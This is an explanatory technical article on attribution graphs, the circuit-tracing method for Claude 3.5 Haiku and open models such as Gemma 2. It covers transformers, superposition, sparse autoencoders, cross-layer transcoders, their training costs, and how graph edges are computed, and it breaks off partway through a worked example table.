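# Attribution Graphs: Tracing the Internal Computation of a Language Model

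## What can be recorded while a language model runs

An attribution graph maps the internal steps by which a language model produced one output from one prompt. Its nodes represent the words of the prompt, the internal units that were active, the parts of the computation that the method failed to capture, and the candidate outputs. Its edges show how strongly each node directly affects later nodes.

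Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published the method in two papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) sets out the technique, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into steps people can follow. The people who run a language model can already save every number it computes, so the need for an attribution graph is not obvious at first.

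### One prompt, step by step

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completed it with "Austin". Haiku is a transformer, as are nearly all current language models. Anthropic does not publish Haiku's dimensions, so the sizes below are for Gemma 2 2B, a small model that anyone can download. *Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2024) describes it in detail. The steps are much the same in any transformer, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the equations.

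A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, word fragments or symbols from a fixed vocabulary (about 256,000 in Gemma 2). Gemma 2 2B then looks up a vector of 2,304 numbers for each token. That vector is the starting state of the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. The model has 26 layers, and each one adds to the stream twice, once through attention and once through a multi-layer perceptron (MLP).

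Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has eight attention heads, and each head computes an attention pattern: for position $i$, a set of weights $a_{ij}$ that sum to one and fix how much the head takes from each position $j$ up to and including $i$. Later positions are off limits. The head then copies information across in those proportions,

$$\text{head output at } i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV},$$

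where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$ and $W_{OV}$ is a learned matrix that selects what to copy. On the Dallas prompt, a head working at the last token, "is", might put most of its weight on "Dallas" and carry information about the city forward.

The MLP layer works on each position separately, using neurons. Neuron $u$ compares the stream with a learned input pattern, passes the result through a nonlinear function $g$, and adds a learned output vector in proportion:

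$$n_u = g(x \cdot w^{\text{in}}_u), \qquad \text{MLP output} = \sum_u n_u\, w^{\text{out}}_u .$$

The number $n_u$ is the neuron's activation. Gemma 2 uses a gated variant that multiplies the first dot product by a second, but each neuron still has one value per position.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by a matrix, $W_U$, to get a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. A decoder then picks the most probable token or samples one according to these probabilities, and appends it to the text. The process then repeats for the next token.

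One property of this design makes tracing possible. Every head and every MLP layer only ever adds to the stream, so the logits are a sum of separate contributions. Leaving aside normalisation steps that rescale the vectors, and a cap that Gemma 2 puts on its final scores,

$$\text{logits} = \Big( x_{\text{embedding}} + \sum \text{head outputs} + \sum \text{MLP outputs} \Big) W_U .$$

A researcher can therefore read off how much any component directly raised the logit for "Austin". The sum leaves out indirect effects. A head in layer 3 may add almost nothing to the logit itself and still matter a great deal, because it activated neurons in layer 10 that raised it. An attribution graph traces these indirect effects.

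### A complete record

Recording all of this takes little code. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) presents software that wraps every module of an open model, so that a researcher can save or overwrite any module's inputs and outputs in a line or two. The standard library for running such models, documented in Hugging Face's *Gemma2*, has built-in options that return the residual stream after every layer and all the attention weights.

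For a 20-token prompt in Gemma 2 2B, the main quantities come to this:

| Quantity | How it multiplies out | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| MLP neuron activations | 26 layers × 9,216 neurons × 20 positions | 4,792,320 |
| Residual stream | 27 snapshots × 2,304 numbers × 20 positions | 1,244,160 |
| Attention weights | 26 layers × 8 heads × 210 permitted pairs of positions | 43,680 |
| Logits for the next token | one per vocabulary entry | about 256,000 |

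For a short prompt, the neuron values alone take up less than ten megabytes at two bytes each, so storage is not a problem. *Gemma 2* lists a "feedforward dim" of 18,432, twice the figure in the first row. The larger number appears to count both input projections of the gated MLP. Hugging Face's default configuration for the model gives 9,216, and only that figure reproduces the Gemma Team's total of 2,024,517,888 parameters outside the embeddings. Google's *Gemma explained* doubles the figure for the 27B model in the same way, reporting 73,728 for two projections of 36,864 each.

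Lack of access limits researchers more than the volume of data does. Commercial interfaces return text and perhaps some probabilities, but no intermediate activations, so an outside researcher cannot record them for a Claude or GPT model. Even when model weights are public, researchers have tended to study weak models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those since February 2023 used models scoring below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing earns about 25%.

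### Repeating the run

The record is also repeatable. A chatbot can give different answers to the same question, mostly because each token is drawn at random from the probabilities the model computes. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) separates the sources of variation and states that a run is deterministic once the weights, input, decoding procedure, random number generator state and numerical environment are fixed. The random draw hardly matters for recording, because the model computes its activations and logits before each draw. A researcher can therefore feed a sampled answer back into the model and recover the activations behind each token.

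The remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so adding them in a different order can change the last digits. The order depends on the hardware and on how many requests the machine handles together (the batch size). *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested two 16-bit number formats and found somewhat more variation with four GPUs than with two, and less with larger batches. Using 32-bit numbers largely removed the problem. Users of a public service can't control any of these conditions. According to an analysis by the company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in Willison (2025), hosted models give different outputs for the same input mainly because server load, and therefore batch size, fluctuates. A researcher with a private copy of Gemma can hold the batch size and hardware fixed. The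 remaining differences are mostly in the trailing digits, and they change the output only when two candidate tokens are nearly tied.

### Why the record is not an explanation

Haiku might have answered the Dallas prompt in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Or it might have used a shortcut that skipped Texas, memorised from a similar sentence during training. In both cases the saved record would be a very long list of numbers ending in a high logit for "Austin", and nobody could tell the two cases apart by looking at it. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares this to having a perfect map of a brain with an electrode on every neuron, and observes that the numbers still "don't add up to an explanation".

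One problem is that a neuron's activation does not show whether it affects the answer. A highly active neuron may not affect it at all, because the vector it adds to the stream can point in a direction that no later component uses, while a weakly active neuron may contribute directly to the winning logit. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues made Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, continue the prompt "The truth is the" with "lie" instead of "truth" by forcing just three neurons in one layer to a high value. A list of activations would not have singled out those three neurons.

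Switching neurons off one at a time to see how the output changes would take nearly five million runs for the 20-token prompt above, and the results could still mislead. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers have disabled part of a model and seen other components change their behaviour and take over its function. A neuron that contributed to the output in the original run can therefore look dispensable in this test.

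The recorded values are also hard to interpret. In the 2022 essay *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares a neural network to a compiled computer program. The parameters correspond to the program's instructions and the activations to the contents of its memory. Someone reverse-engineering a program has no variable names, and may not even know where in memory one variable stops and the next begins. Olah argues that an instruction like "add 5 to x" means nothing until one knows what x is, and that a weight connecting two neurons is likewise meaningless until one knows what the neurons mean. Nobody can avoid this problem by tabulating what the model does on every input, because Gemma's vocabulary allows roughly 10^108 different 20-token prompts.

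### Neurons, superposition and features

Each neuron might be one variable. The function $g$ acts on each neuron separately, which distinguishes neurons from arbitrary mixtures of them, and Olah and Ferrando et al. both argue that this encourages a network to align its concepts with its neurons. This sometimes happens in image models, where researchers have found neurons that respond to curves or to cars.

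Individual neurons in language models are often hard to interpret because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Knowing that such a neuron fired is not enough to tell which of those things it was responding to. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to spread each concept across many neurons and use each neuron for many concepts.

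For example, two neurons can represent three concepts if each concept has a direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the others. Suppose each concept has strength 1 when present. If only A is present, measuring along the three directions gives 1 for A and −½ for B and C. Discarding the negative readings leaves the right answer. If A and B are both present, each reads ½ and C reads −1, so the same rule still identifies the right concepts, but at half the strength. If all three are present, the vectors cancel and every reading is zero. Extra concepts therefore cause little error as long as few of them occur together, and most concepts are absent from most text.

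Ameisen and colleagues write that superposition is "thought to be" one reason for polysemantic neurons. Researchers dispute this hypothesis, partly because individual neurons are more usable than it might suggest. Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons become easier to interpret at higher activations, and they note that graphs built directly from MLP neurons can still yield useful insights.

The proposed remedy is to replace neurons with features. In practice, a feature is a learned unit that is inactive most of the time and often responds to one recognisable concept. Researchers obtain features by training a second network to imitate part of the language model. For the Dallas prompt, a feature for Texas would be far more informative than thousands of half-active neurons that each relate to Texas and to other things.

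Defining a feature more precisely than that is hard. Olah considers several definitions. Defining it as any property of the input that a person can put into words would exclude concepts that people lack. Defining it as any function of the input would make a "car and cat detector" count as much as a car detector, which seems wrong. Olah leans towards defining features as the independent units into which a network's activity can be broken, and also suggests that they might be whatever a network would dedicate a neuron to if it had neurons to spare. Neither definition tells a researcher how to check that a given unit is a feature. Lindsey and colleagues concede that their own notion "remains fuzzy".

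Neuron activations can be recorded directly from the model, but features are inferred using a second network whose size researchers have to choose. Any analysis built on features depends on that inference. Ameisen and colleagues trained versions of this network for Haiku with totals ranging from 300,000 to 30 million features, and nothing in Haiku determines the right number.

### How the method developed

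The approach grew out of work on image classifiers. In 2020 Olah and others traced circuits, small groups of connected neurons that carry out a recognisable task, through one such model. Polysemantic neurons made this hard to do in language models, and in 2023 several groups turned to sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's activations at one point as a few active features from a large set. These features make the activations at that point readable but don't show how the model computes later activations from them. Transcoders, as Hugging Face's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-transcoders* defines them, reconstruct an MLP layer's output from its input, so they approximate the computation within that layer. In 2024 Jacob Dunefsky and colleagues used transcoders to trace circuits through language models. Ameisen and colleagues published their attribution graphs in March 2025 and describe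 the core logic as essentially the same, extended to transcoders that span several layers. Open-source tools released in May 2025 let researchers outside Anthropic compute graphs for public models. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* has since added sparse autoencoders and transcoders for every layer of Gemma 3, the successor to the model whose neuron count appears in the table above.

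## Replacing neurons with readable features

A sparse autoencoder and a transcoder have almost the same design. Each encodes a vector $x$ from inside the language model as a few active features and builds an output vector from them:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{output} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

Each entry of $f$ is the activation of one feature. For each feature, the encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ holds the pattern in $x$ that activates it, and the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ holds the vector that the feature contributes to the output. The function $\sigma$ sets weak entries to zero, and the vectors $b$ are learned offsets. An autoencoder is trained to reproduce $x$ itself, while a transcoder is trained to reproduce the output that an MLP layer computes from $x$.

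### States and computations

To trace a computation with autoencoders, a researcher has to link earlier features to later ones, usually across an MLP layer. An autoencoder feature is typically a mixture of many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function, so its effect on later features depends on what else is in the residual stream.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, illustrate the problem with a feature for Polish surnames that sits before an MLP layer. An experiment on one prompt might show that this feature helps to activate some feature after the layer. The experiment would not show whether a feature for English surnames would do the same on another prompt, or whether there are prompts where the Polish feature is active and the later feature stays off. The usual estimate of influence has the same weakness. It multiplies the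 earlier activation $z$ by the rate at which the later activation $z'$ changes with it:

$$z \,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial z} = z \,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z},$$

where $y$ is the activation of the MLP layer in between. The factor $\partial y / \partial z$ varies from prompt to prompt. Averaging over many prompts gives a general figure, but one that no longer describes any particular prompt.

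With transcoders the estimate becomes much simpler. Leaving normalisation aside, the contribution of feature $i$ in layer $l$ to feature $i'$ in a later layer $l'$, at the same token, is

$$z_i^{(l)} \,\big( d_i^{(l)} \cdot e_{i'}^{(l')} \big),$$

where $z_i^{(l)}$ is the earlier feature's activation, $d_i^{(l)}$ is its decoder vector and $e_{i'}^{(l')}$ is the later feature's encoder vector. Only the activation depends on the prompt. If the dot product of the two vectors is 0.5 and the earlier feature has an activation of 4, it adds 2 to the later feature's input, whatever else is in the text. The MLP layer's nonlinear functions no longer appear, because the transcoder has taken their place.

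Because a feature's vectors are fixed, a researcher can also learn about it without running the model on any text, by comparing its encoder vector with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. For one feature in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, Dunefsky and colleagues found that the best-matching tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are pieces of European surnames, mostly Polish.

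Imitating a computation does not seem to make features harder to read. Dunefsky and colleagues mixed 50 random transcoder features from one layer of Pythia-410M, a small open model, with 50 autoencoder features from the same layer. They judged each feature from the texts that activated it most, without knowing which method had produced it, and saw a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features. The sample is too small to rank the two methods, but it would probably have shown if transcoder features were much harder to read.

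### Skip transcoders

A transcoder has a harder task than an autoencoder, which receives the vector it must reproduce. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, measured how much the model's prediction loss rose when they replaced the real output with each network's. On Pythia-160M, with 32 active features, the loss rose by 1.10% for an autoencoder and 1.23% for a transcoder.

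Their remedy is the skip transcoder, which adds a direct linear path from input to output:

$$\text{output} = W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2 .$$

Here $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the encoder and decoder, and TopK keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero. $W_{\text{skip}}$ captures the linear part of the MLP layer's behaviour, and the features represent the rest. In the same Pythia test, the loss increase fell to 0.73%. On Gemma 2 2B, it was 0.53%, compared with 1.60% for autoencoders.

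Skip transcoder features were no less readable than autoencoder features. Paulo and colleagues had a language model write an explanation of each feature and then use it to judge which new texts would activate that feature. On Gemma 2 2B, these judgements were right 79.6% of the time for skip transcoders and 75.8% for autoencoders, compared with 50% for guessing. The drawback is that $W_{\text{skip}}$ is one large matrix with no features in it. Attribution can pass through it because it is linear, but Paulo and colleagues left its interpretation to future work.

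### Building a cross-layer transcoder

The transcoders above each cover a single layer. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

The encoder works as before. For layer $\ell$ and one token position,

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big),$$

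where $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream, $W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}$ has one row for each feature of that layer, and $a^{\ell}$ lists the resulting activations. JumpReLU compares each number with a threshold:

$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Each feature has its own positive threshold $\theta$, learned in training. With a threshold of 2, an input of 1.9 becomes 0 and an input of 2.1 stays 2.1. The more common ReLU function cuts off only at zero, so it would let the 1.9 through. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) notes that a threshold better separates which features are active from how active they are. Training the threshold relies on an approximate gradient, because a tiny change in $\theta$ usually changes nothing in the output and so provides no gradient to follow.

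The decoder is the new part. The CLT's reconstruction of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'},$$

where $W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ holds the vectors that features of layer $\ell'$ add at layer $\ell$. In a three-layer model, features of layer 1 would contribute to all three outputs, features of layer 2 to the second and third, and features of layer 3 only to the third. A feature has a single activation at each token but a separate decoder vector for each layer it can write to, so its effect can differ from layer to layer.

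During training the language model itself stays unchanged. The CLT learns from recorded MLP inputs and outputs, and its training minimises the sum of two quantities. One is the squared error, added up over all $L$ layers:

$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \big\| \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \big\|^2 ,$$

where $y^{\ell}$ is the true MLP output. On its own, this would encourage the CLT to use as many features as it could. The other quantity penalises active features:

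$$L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\!\big( c \cdot \| W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell} \| \cdot a_i^{\ell} \big) .$$

$N$ is the number of features per layer and $a_i^{\ell}$ is the activation of feature $i$ in layer $\ell$. $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ is the vector formed by joining all of that feature's decoder vectors end to end, and the double bars denote its length. Researchers choose the constants $\lambda$ and $c$ by hand.

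The tanh function rises almost in a straight line from zero and then flattens out at 1. If the quantity in brackets is 0.1, the feature adds about 0.1 to the sum. At 1 it adds 0.76, and at 3 or 300 it adds practically 1. The penalty is therefore close to a count of the active features. Dunefsky and colleagues had penalised the sum of the activations, which gives a strongly active feature a large penalty even when it is clearly necessary. The penalty includes the decoder length because training could otherwise make the penalty arbitrarily small by shrinking every activation and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate.

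Raising $\lambda$ reduces the number of active features but increases the error. Choosing $\lambda$ takes judgement, and Ameisen and colleagues aimed for active features in the low hundreds because graphs at that level looked interpretable to them.

### How closely the features reproduce the model

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs of various sizes on two models. One was Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the other was a small 18-layer research model, known as 18L, that had only gone through pretraining. For the largest CLT on each, they report:

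| | 18L | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features, all layers together | 10 million | 30 million |
| Training tokens | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
| Normalised reconstruction error | about 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Average features active per token | 88 | 235 |

The normalised error is roughly the share of the MLP outputs that the features fail to reproduce. For Haiku, it is more than a fifth, even with 30 million features. But the features still give a much simpler description than the neurons do. In both CLTs, fewer than one feature in 100,000 is active at a typical token, so a 20-token prompt in 18L involves about 1,800 feature activations. The table of neuron activations for Gemma 2 2B had nearly five million entries for a prompt of that length.

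Larger CLTs had lower error on both 18L and Haiku. The number of active features stayed about the same on 18L and fell on Haiku. Larger CLTs also trained for longer, so the improvement is not due to the extra features alone. A larger dictionary also tends to split one concept into several narrower features.

A more demanding test is to run the model with the CLT in place of its MLP layers. Ameisen and colleagues call this the replacement model. Attention works as usual, but features now produce every MLP output. An error in an early layer changes the input to all later ones, so the CLT receives vectors unlike those it was trained on. For 18L, the largest replacement model's most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts.

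That percentage depends heavily on the prompts. Ameisen and colleagues took random short passages from the Pile, a public text collection, excluding its books. They kept only the cases where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. One passage, apparently from a patent, ends "the optical fiber 104 is optically", and the next word is "coupled". Leaving out confident predictions makes the test harder than ordinary text, much of which is easy to predict. Because the test also excludes wrong predictions, the 50% figure doesn't show whether the replacement model reproduces the original's mistakes.

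The replacement model's output differs from the original model's half the time, which makes it a poor basis for explaining the original. The graphs therefore use a version fitted to a single prompt, with error nodes that add back the part of each MLP output that the features don't reproduce.

On the same test, CLTs did better than per-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues also tried keeping only the most active neurons, but both kinds of transcoder did much better on reconstruction error, sparsity and readability. The case against neurons has since weakened. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that many late-layer transcoder features match single neurons, and that neurons with a small trained correction reproduce a model's predictions better than transcoders do.

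### One feature for many layers

Features are allowed to span layers mainly because models write the same information at more than one layer. In many models the residual stream grows exponentially in length from layer to layer, and Ameisen and colleagues saw this in 18L too. Each layer rescales the stream before using it, so if the stream becomes ten times as long, a signal that has stayed the same size is only a tenth as large after rescaling. Later layers have to write the information again, more strongly, to keep it usable.

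Per-layer transcoders need a new feature each time a signal repeats in a later layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a seven-step path in the per-layer graph made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. In the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) graph, features in layer 1 replaced the whole chain. A cross-layer feature can do this because it detects Copenhagen once and has a decoder vector for each later layer where the signal recurs. Some cross-layer features contribute mainly to one or a few layers, while others have strong outputs through the last layer.

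To measure the effect, Ameisen and colleagues calculated the average length of the paths from the prompt's tokens to the output, weighting paths by their influence. With 10 million features each, the average was 2.3 steps for the CLT and 3.7 for the per-layer transcoders. Both averages come from a single prompt, an analogy about capital cities, so they are not typical values for text in general. The researchers also plotted path lengths averaged over a set of pretraining prompts, and describe shorter paths as one of the most important advantages of CLTs.

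Shorter paths are easier to trace. If a per-layer transcoder lacks a Copenhagen feature at one layer, the chain breaks there and a researcher can't follow it back to the prompt. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) makes such a break less likely because its paths have fewer links. But the original model may compute the signal one layer at a time, in which case the CLT's shortcut misrepresents the mechanism.

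CLTs also need far more parameters than per-layer transcoders. For the same number of features, they have as many encoder parameters but around $L/2$ times as many decoder parameters. For Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, a CLT with 2 million features spread evenly across the layers needs 351 decoder matrices, compared with 26 for per-layer transcoders. The CLT has about 67 billion parameters in total, compared with 9 billion for the per-layer transcoders and fewer than 3 billion for Gemma itself.

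A fair comparison between cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) and per-layer transcoders should give both the same training compute, which lets the per-layer transcoders have more features. Ameisen and colleagues report that CLTs were then better on some metrics and comparable on others, because they need far fewer features for the same performance. They add that per-layer transcoders may be easier for other groups to build and could give interesting results.

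Several groups have used per-layer transcoders. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traces circuits with transcoders of 163,840 features each. The collection that Google DeepMind (2025) released in December has transcoders for every layer of Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but it has cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

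### The cost of training

Ameisen and colleagues do not give the cost of their Haiku run, but they estimate what a CLT would cost for two open models, in hours on an H100, a widely used data-centre GPU:

| Model | Features | Training tokens | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | about 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | about 3,844 |

On a single machine with eight GPUs, the smaller run would take a little over a day and the larger one about 20 days. The larger run needs 18 times as much compute for a model four or five times the size. More features and more tokens account for a factor of 7.5, and the rest comes from the 9B model's greater width and depth. These estimates assume the GPUs reach half their theoretical speed. They cover one successful run and exclude the trial runs needed to choose $\lambda$ and the other settings.

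Two techniques reduce the computation required. A plain implementation multiplies every feature's activation by its decoder vectors, although nearly all the activations are zero. According to McDougall and colleagues, skipping the zeros makes computation grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead of with its square. They also start training from a multi-layer network assembled from single-layer ones they have already trained. Simply joining these together produced many copies of the same concept at different layers, so they now pick features from the earliest layers first and drop any later feature that closely resembles one already chosen.

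Until recently, researchers outside the large companies had few tools for doing this themselves. Anthropic has not released its training code, and the open alternatives mostly handled only part of the work or only models the size of GPT-2. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, March 2026) introduced an open-source library that covers the whole process, from recording activations to displaying the finished graph.

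The library deals with three practical obstacles:

- **Memory.** A large CLT doesn't fit on one GPU. The usual way of using several GPUs puts a full copy of the network on each, which is no help here. CLT-Forge gives each GPU a share of the features and adds up their partial outputs.
- **Storage.** Training needs the inputs and outputs of every MLP layer for hundreds of millions of tokens. Saving them once is faster than recomputing them, but it took about 20 terabytes for a run on Llama 3.2 1B. Storing each number in eight bits and compressing the files reduced this to around 4 terabytes. The rounding is not free, as it introduces an error that Draye and colleagues put at 12.5%.
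- **Wasted computation.** Early in training many features are active and ordinary matrix multiplication is faster. The library monitors the number of active features and switches to looking up only those once there are few enough.

With this setup, Draye and colleagues trained a CLT on Llama 3.2 1B with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, about a million in all. Training took 17 hours and 35 minutes on one machine with eight H100s, using 307 million tokens. The CLT explained 74.6% of the variance in the MLP outputs, somewhat less than the Haiku CLT and much less than the one for 18L. An average of 22.5 features were active.

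The Llama run used about 141 GPU hours. A common rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per training token, comes close to both of the Gemma estimates above but gives only about 20 GPU hours for the Llama run, so the software could probably be made much faster. Even so, a university group with one such machine can now train a CLT for a billion-parameter model in less than a day, and choose its own model and training text.

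Larger models still require a lot of memory and computing power, which Draye and colleagues name among the main limits of the method. They also tried to train the CLT directly for better graphs, by rewarding it when more of the influence on the output ran through features and less through errors. The results were unstable and noisy, so they went back to minimising the squared error and relied on that to improve the graphs.

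## Computing the graph backward from an output

A researcher with a trained transcoder can compute an attribution graph for any prompt. They run the model forward once on the prompt, save the values, choose an output token and trace backward to find what produced it.

Tracing "rolls back" the computation only in the sense that it calculates derivatives backward through the model. The model itself never runs in reverse, and it couldn't recover the Dallas prompt from "Austin", because many prompts lead to that word. The software used for training neural networks can find, in one backward pass, how fast a chosen number in the model changes with every earlier number. Training uses these rates to adjust the model's weights, while tracing leaves the weights unchanged and uses the rates to split the chosen number into contributions from earlier parts of the model.

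In an ordinary language model, the credits from this split don't always sum to the output. Suppose an attention head gives an earlier token a weight of 0.5 and copies a value of 4 from it, so its output is 2. Multiplying each quantity by the rate at which the output changes with it credits the weight with 0.5 × 4 = 2 and the copied value with 4 × 0.5 = 2. The credits sum to 4, twice the output. If the weight is treated as a constant, only the copied value gets credit, and its credit of 2 equals the output. The method treats such quantities as constants throughout the model.

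### The local replacement model

For a single prompt, a researcher can cancel the errors that build up in the replacement model. At each layer and token position, the saved MLP output $y^{\ell}$ differs from the features' reconstruction $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ by a vector

$$e^{\ell} = y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell},$$

which the researcher adds back as a constant. The researcher also fixes every attention pattern at its saved value, along with the denominators by which the normalisation steps divide the residual stream. The result is the local replacement model. "Local" means that the constants belong to this prompt and would be wrong for any other.

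The local replacement model's output matches the original model's exactly, apart from rounding. Both models start from the same token embeddings. First-layer attention uses the original model's fixed pattern, so it adds the same vectors to the residual stream. The features then receive the same input as the original MLP layer, and their reconstruction plus the error equals that layer's output. The second layer therefore starts from the same residual stream, and the same argument applies to each later layer, up to the logits.

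The local replacement model matches the original model's output on the prompt by construction, so the match is not evidence that the features are right. The output would match even if the transcoder had random weights, because the error vectors would make up the difference. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and can diverge from it further away. Researchers have to test separately whether the two models respond similarly to a change.

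*ADAG* (2026), which describes software for tracing and labelling graphs, leaves the forward pass unchanged and modifies only the backward pass to treat certain quantities as constants, so in practice there is no need to build a second network.

With those quantities fixed, what remains is simple. Everything that earlier components added to the residual stream reaches a feature's encoder through fixed linear steps. The input to a feature $t$ is therefore a plain sum over earlier sources $s$,

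$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t},$$

where $A_{s \to t}$ is the contribution of source $s$. (If a transcoder has learned offsets, they add a constant.) The only nonlinear step left in the local replacement model is the one that turns a feature's input into its activation, such as the JumpReLU threshold.

Because the attention patterns are held fixed, the graph shows what information a head moved from one token to another, but not why the head attended to the source token. Explaining that requires a separate analysis.

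### Nodes and edges

The graph has four types of node:

| Node | Number in the graph | Incoming edges | Outgoing edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | one per prompt token | no | yes |
| Feature | one per active feature at each position | yes | yes |
| Error | one per layer and position | no | yes |
| Output | one per candidate next token | yes | no |

Inactive features have no nodes. Error nodes have no incoming edges because the method doesn't explain what produced the error, so a backward trace stops when it reaches one.

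There are usually only a few output nodes. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* used the fewest tokens that together held 95% of the next-token probability, up to a maximum of ten. There are far more feature nodes. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a CLT with exactly 360 active features per token for Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers. A 20-token prompt would give 7,200 feature nodes, 720 error nodes and 20 embedding nodes, with well over ten million possible edges between them.

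For an edge between two features in a CLT, Ameisen and colleagues give the formula

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(W_{\text{dec},\,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\big)^{T}\; J_{\ell \to t}\; W_{\text{enc},\,t} .$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source feature in layer $\ell_s$, and $W_{\text{dec},\,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}$ is the decoder vector that the feature adds to the stream at layer $\ell$. $W_{\text{enc},\,t}$ is the encoder vector of the target feature in the later layer $\ell_t$. The frozen Jacobian $J_{\ell \to t}$ maps a vector added at layer $\ell$ and the source's position to the resulting vector at the target's layer and position, with attention patterns and normalisation held fixed. Everything to the right of $a_s$ is the connection's weight $w_{s \to t}$, so an edge is the source activation multiplied by this weight.

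The sum covers every layer from the source's up to the one before the target's. If the source is in layer 10 and the target in layer 13, the sum includes the source's contributions at layers 10, 11 and 12. If their weights were 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the total weight would be 0.8. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes the edge as an aggregate of these contributions. The finished graph shows only the total, not which layer contributed most. With per-layer transcoders, the sum has a single term. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses them for Gemma 3 4B, so each edge is the product of decoder, Jacobian and encoder.

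The Jacobian is itself a sum, over all the paths $p$ by which a vector can travel from source to target:

$$J = \sum_{p} \prod_{i} \pi_i, \qquad \pi_i = \begin{cases} I & \text{along the residual stream} \\ a^{h}\, OV_{h} & \text{through attention head } h. \end{cases}$$

At each layer, a vector can stay in place in the residual stream, which leaves it unchanged (the identity matrix $I$), or an attention head can copy it, which multiplies it by the attention weight $a^{h}$ and the head's copying matrix $OV_h$. The formula omits the rescaling from the fixed normalisation steps. An edge between two positions needs at least one attention step. It excludes paths through another feature, which appear in the graph as two or more edges with that feature's node in between.

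In Gemma 2 2B, which has eight heads per layer, two features at the same position and ten layers apart have nine routes between them at each layer. That gives about 3.5 billion paths, not counting those that pass through other tokens. The backward pass adds up all the paths without listing them. It starts with the target's encoder vector at the point where the target feature receives its input, and carries it back through the fixed steps to every earlier layer and position. At each source, the software takes the dot product of the vector that arrives there and the vector the source added. One backward pass therefore gives every edge into one target, and the software repeats this for each target node.

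An embedding node adds the token's embedding, and an error node adds the error itself. For an output node, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* starts from the token's column of the output matrix $W_U$ minus the average of all the columns. Subtracting the average removes effects that raise every logit equally and so don't change the probabilities.

### A worked example

Take the Dallas prompt again, with invented numbers. The target is a "say Austin" feature at the last token, "is", meaning a feature that raises the logit for "Austin". It has four sources:

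| Source | Calculation | Contribution | Share of absolute total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Say a capital" feature, also at "is" | 2 × 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.533 |
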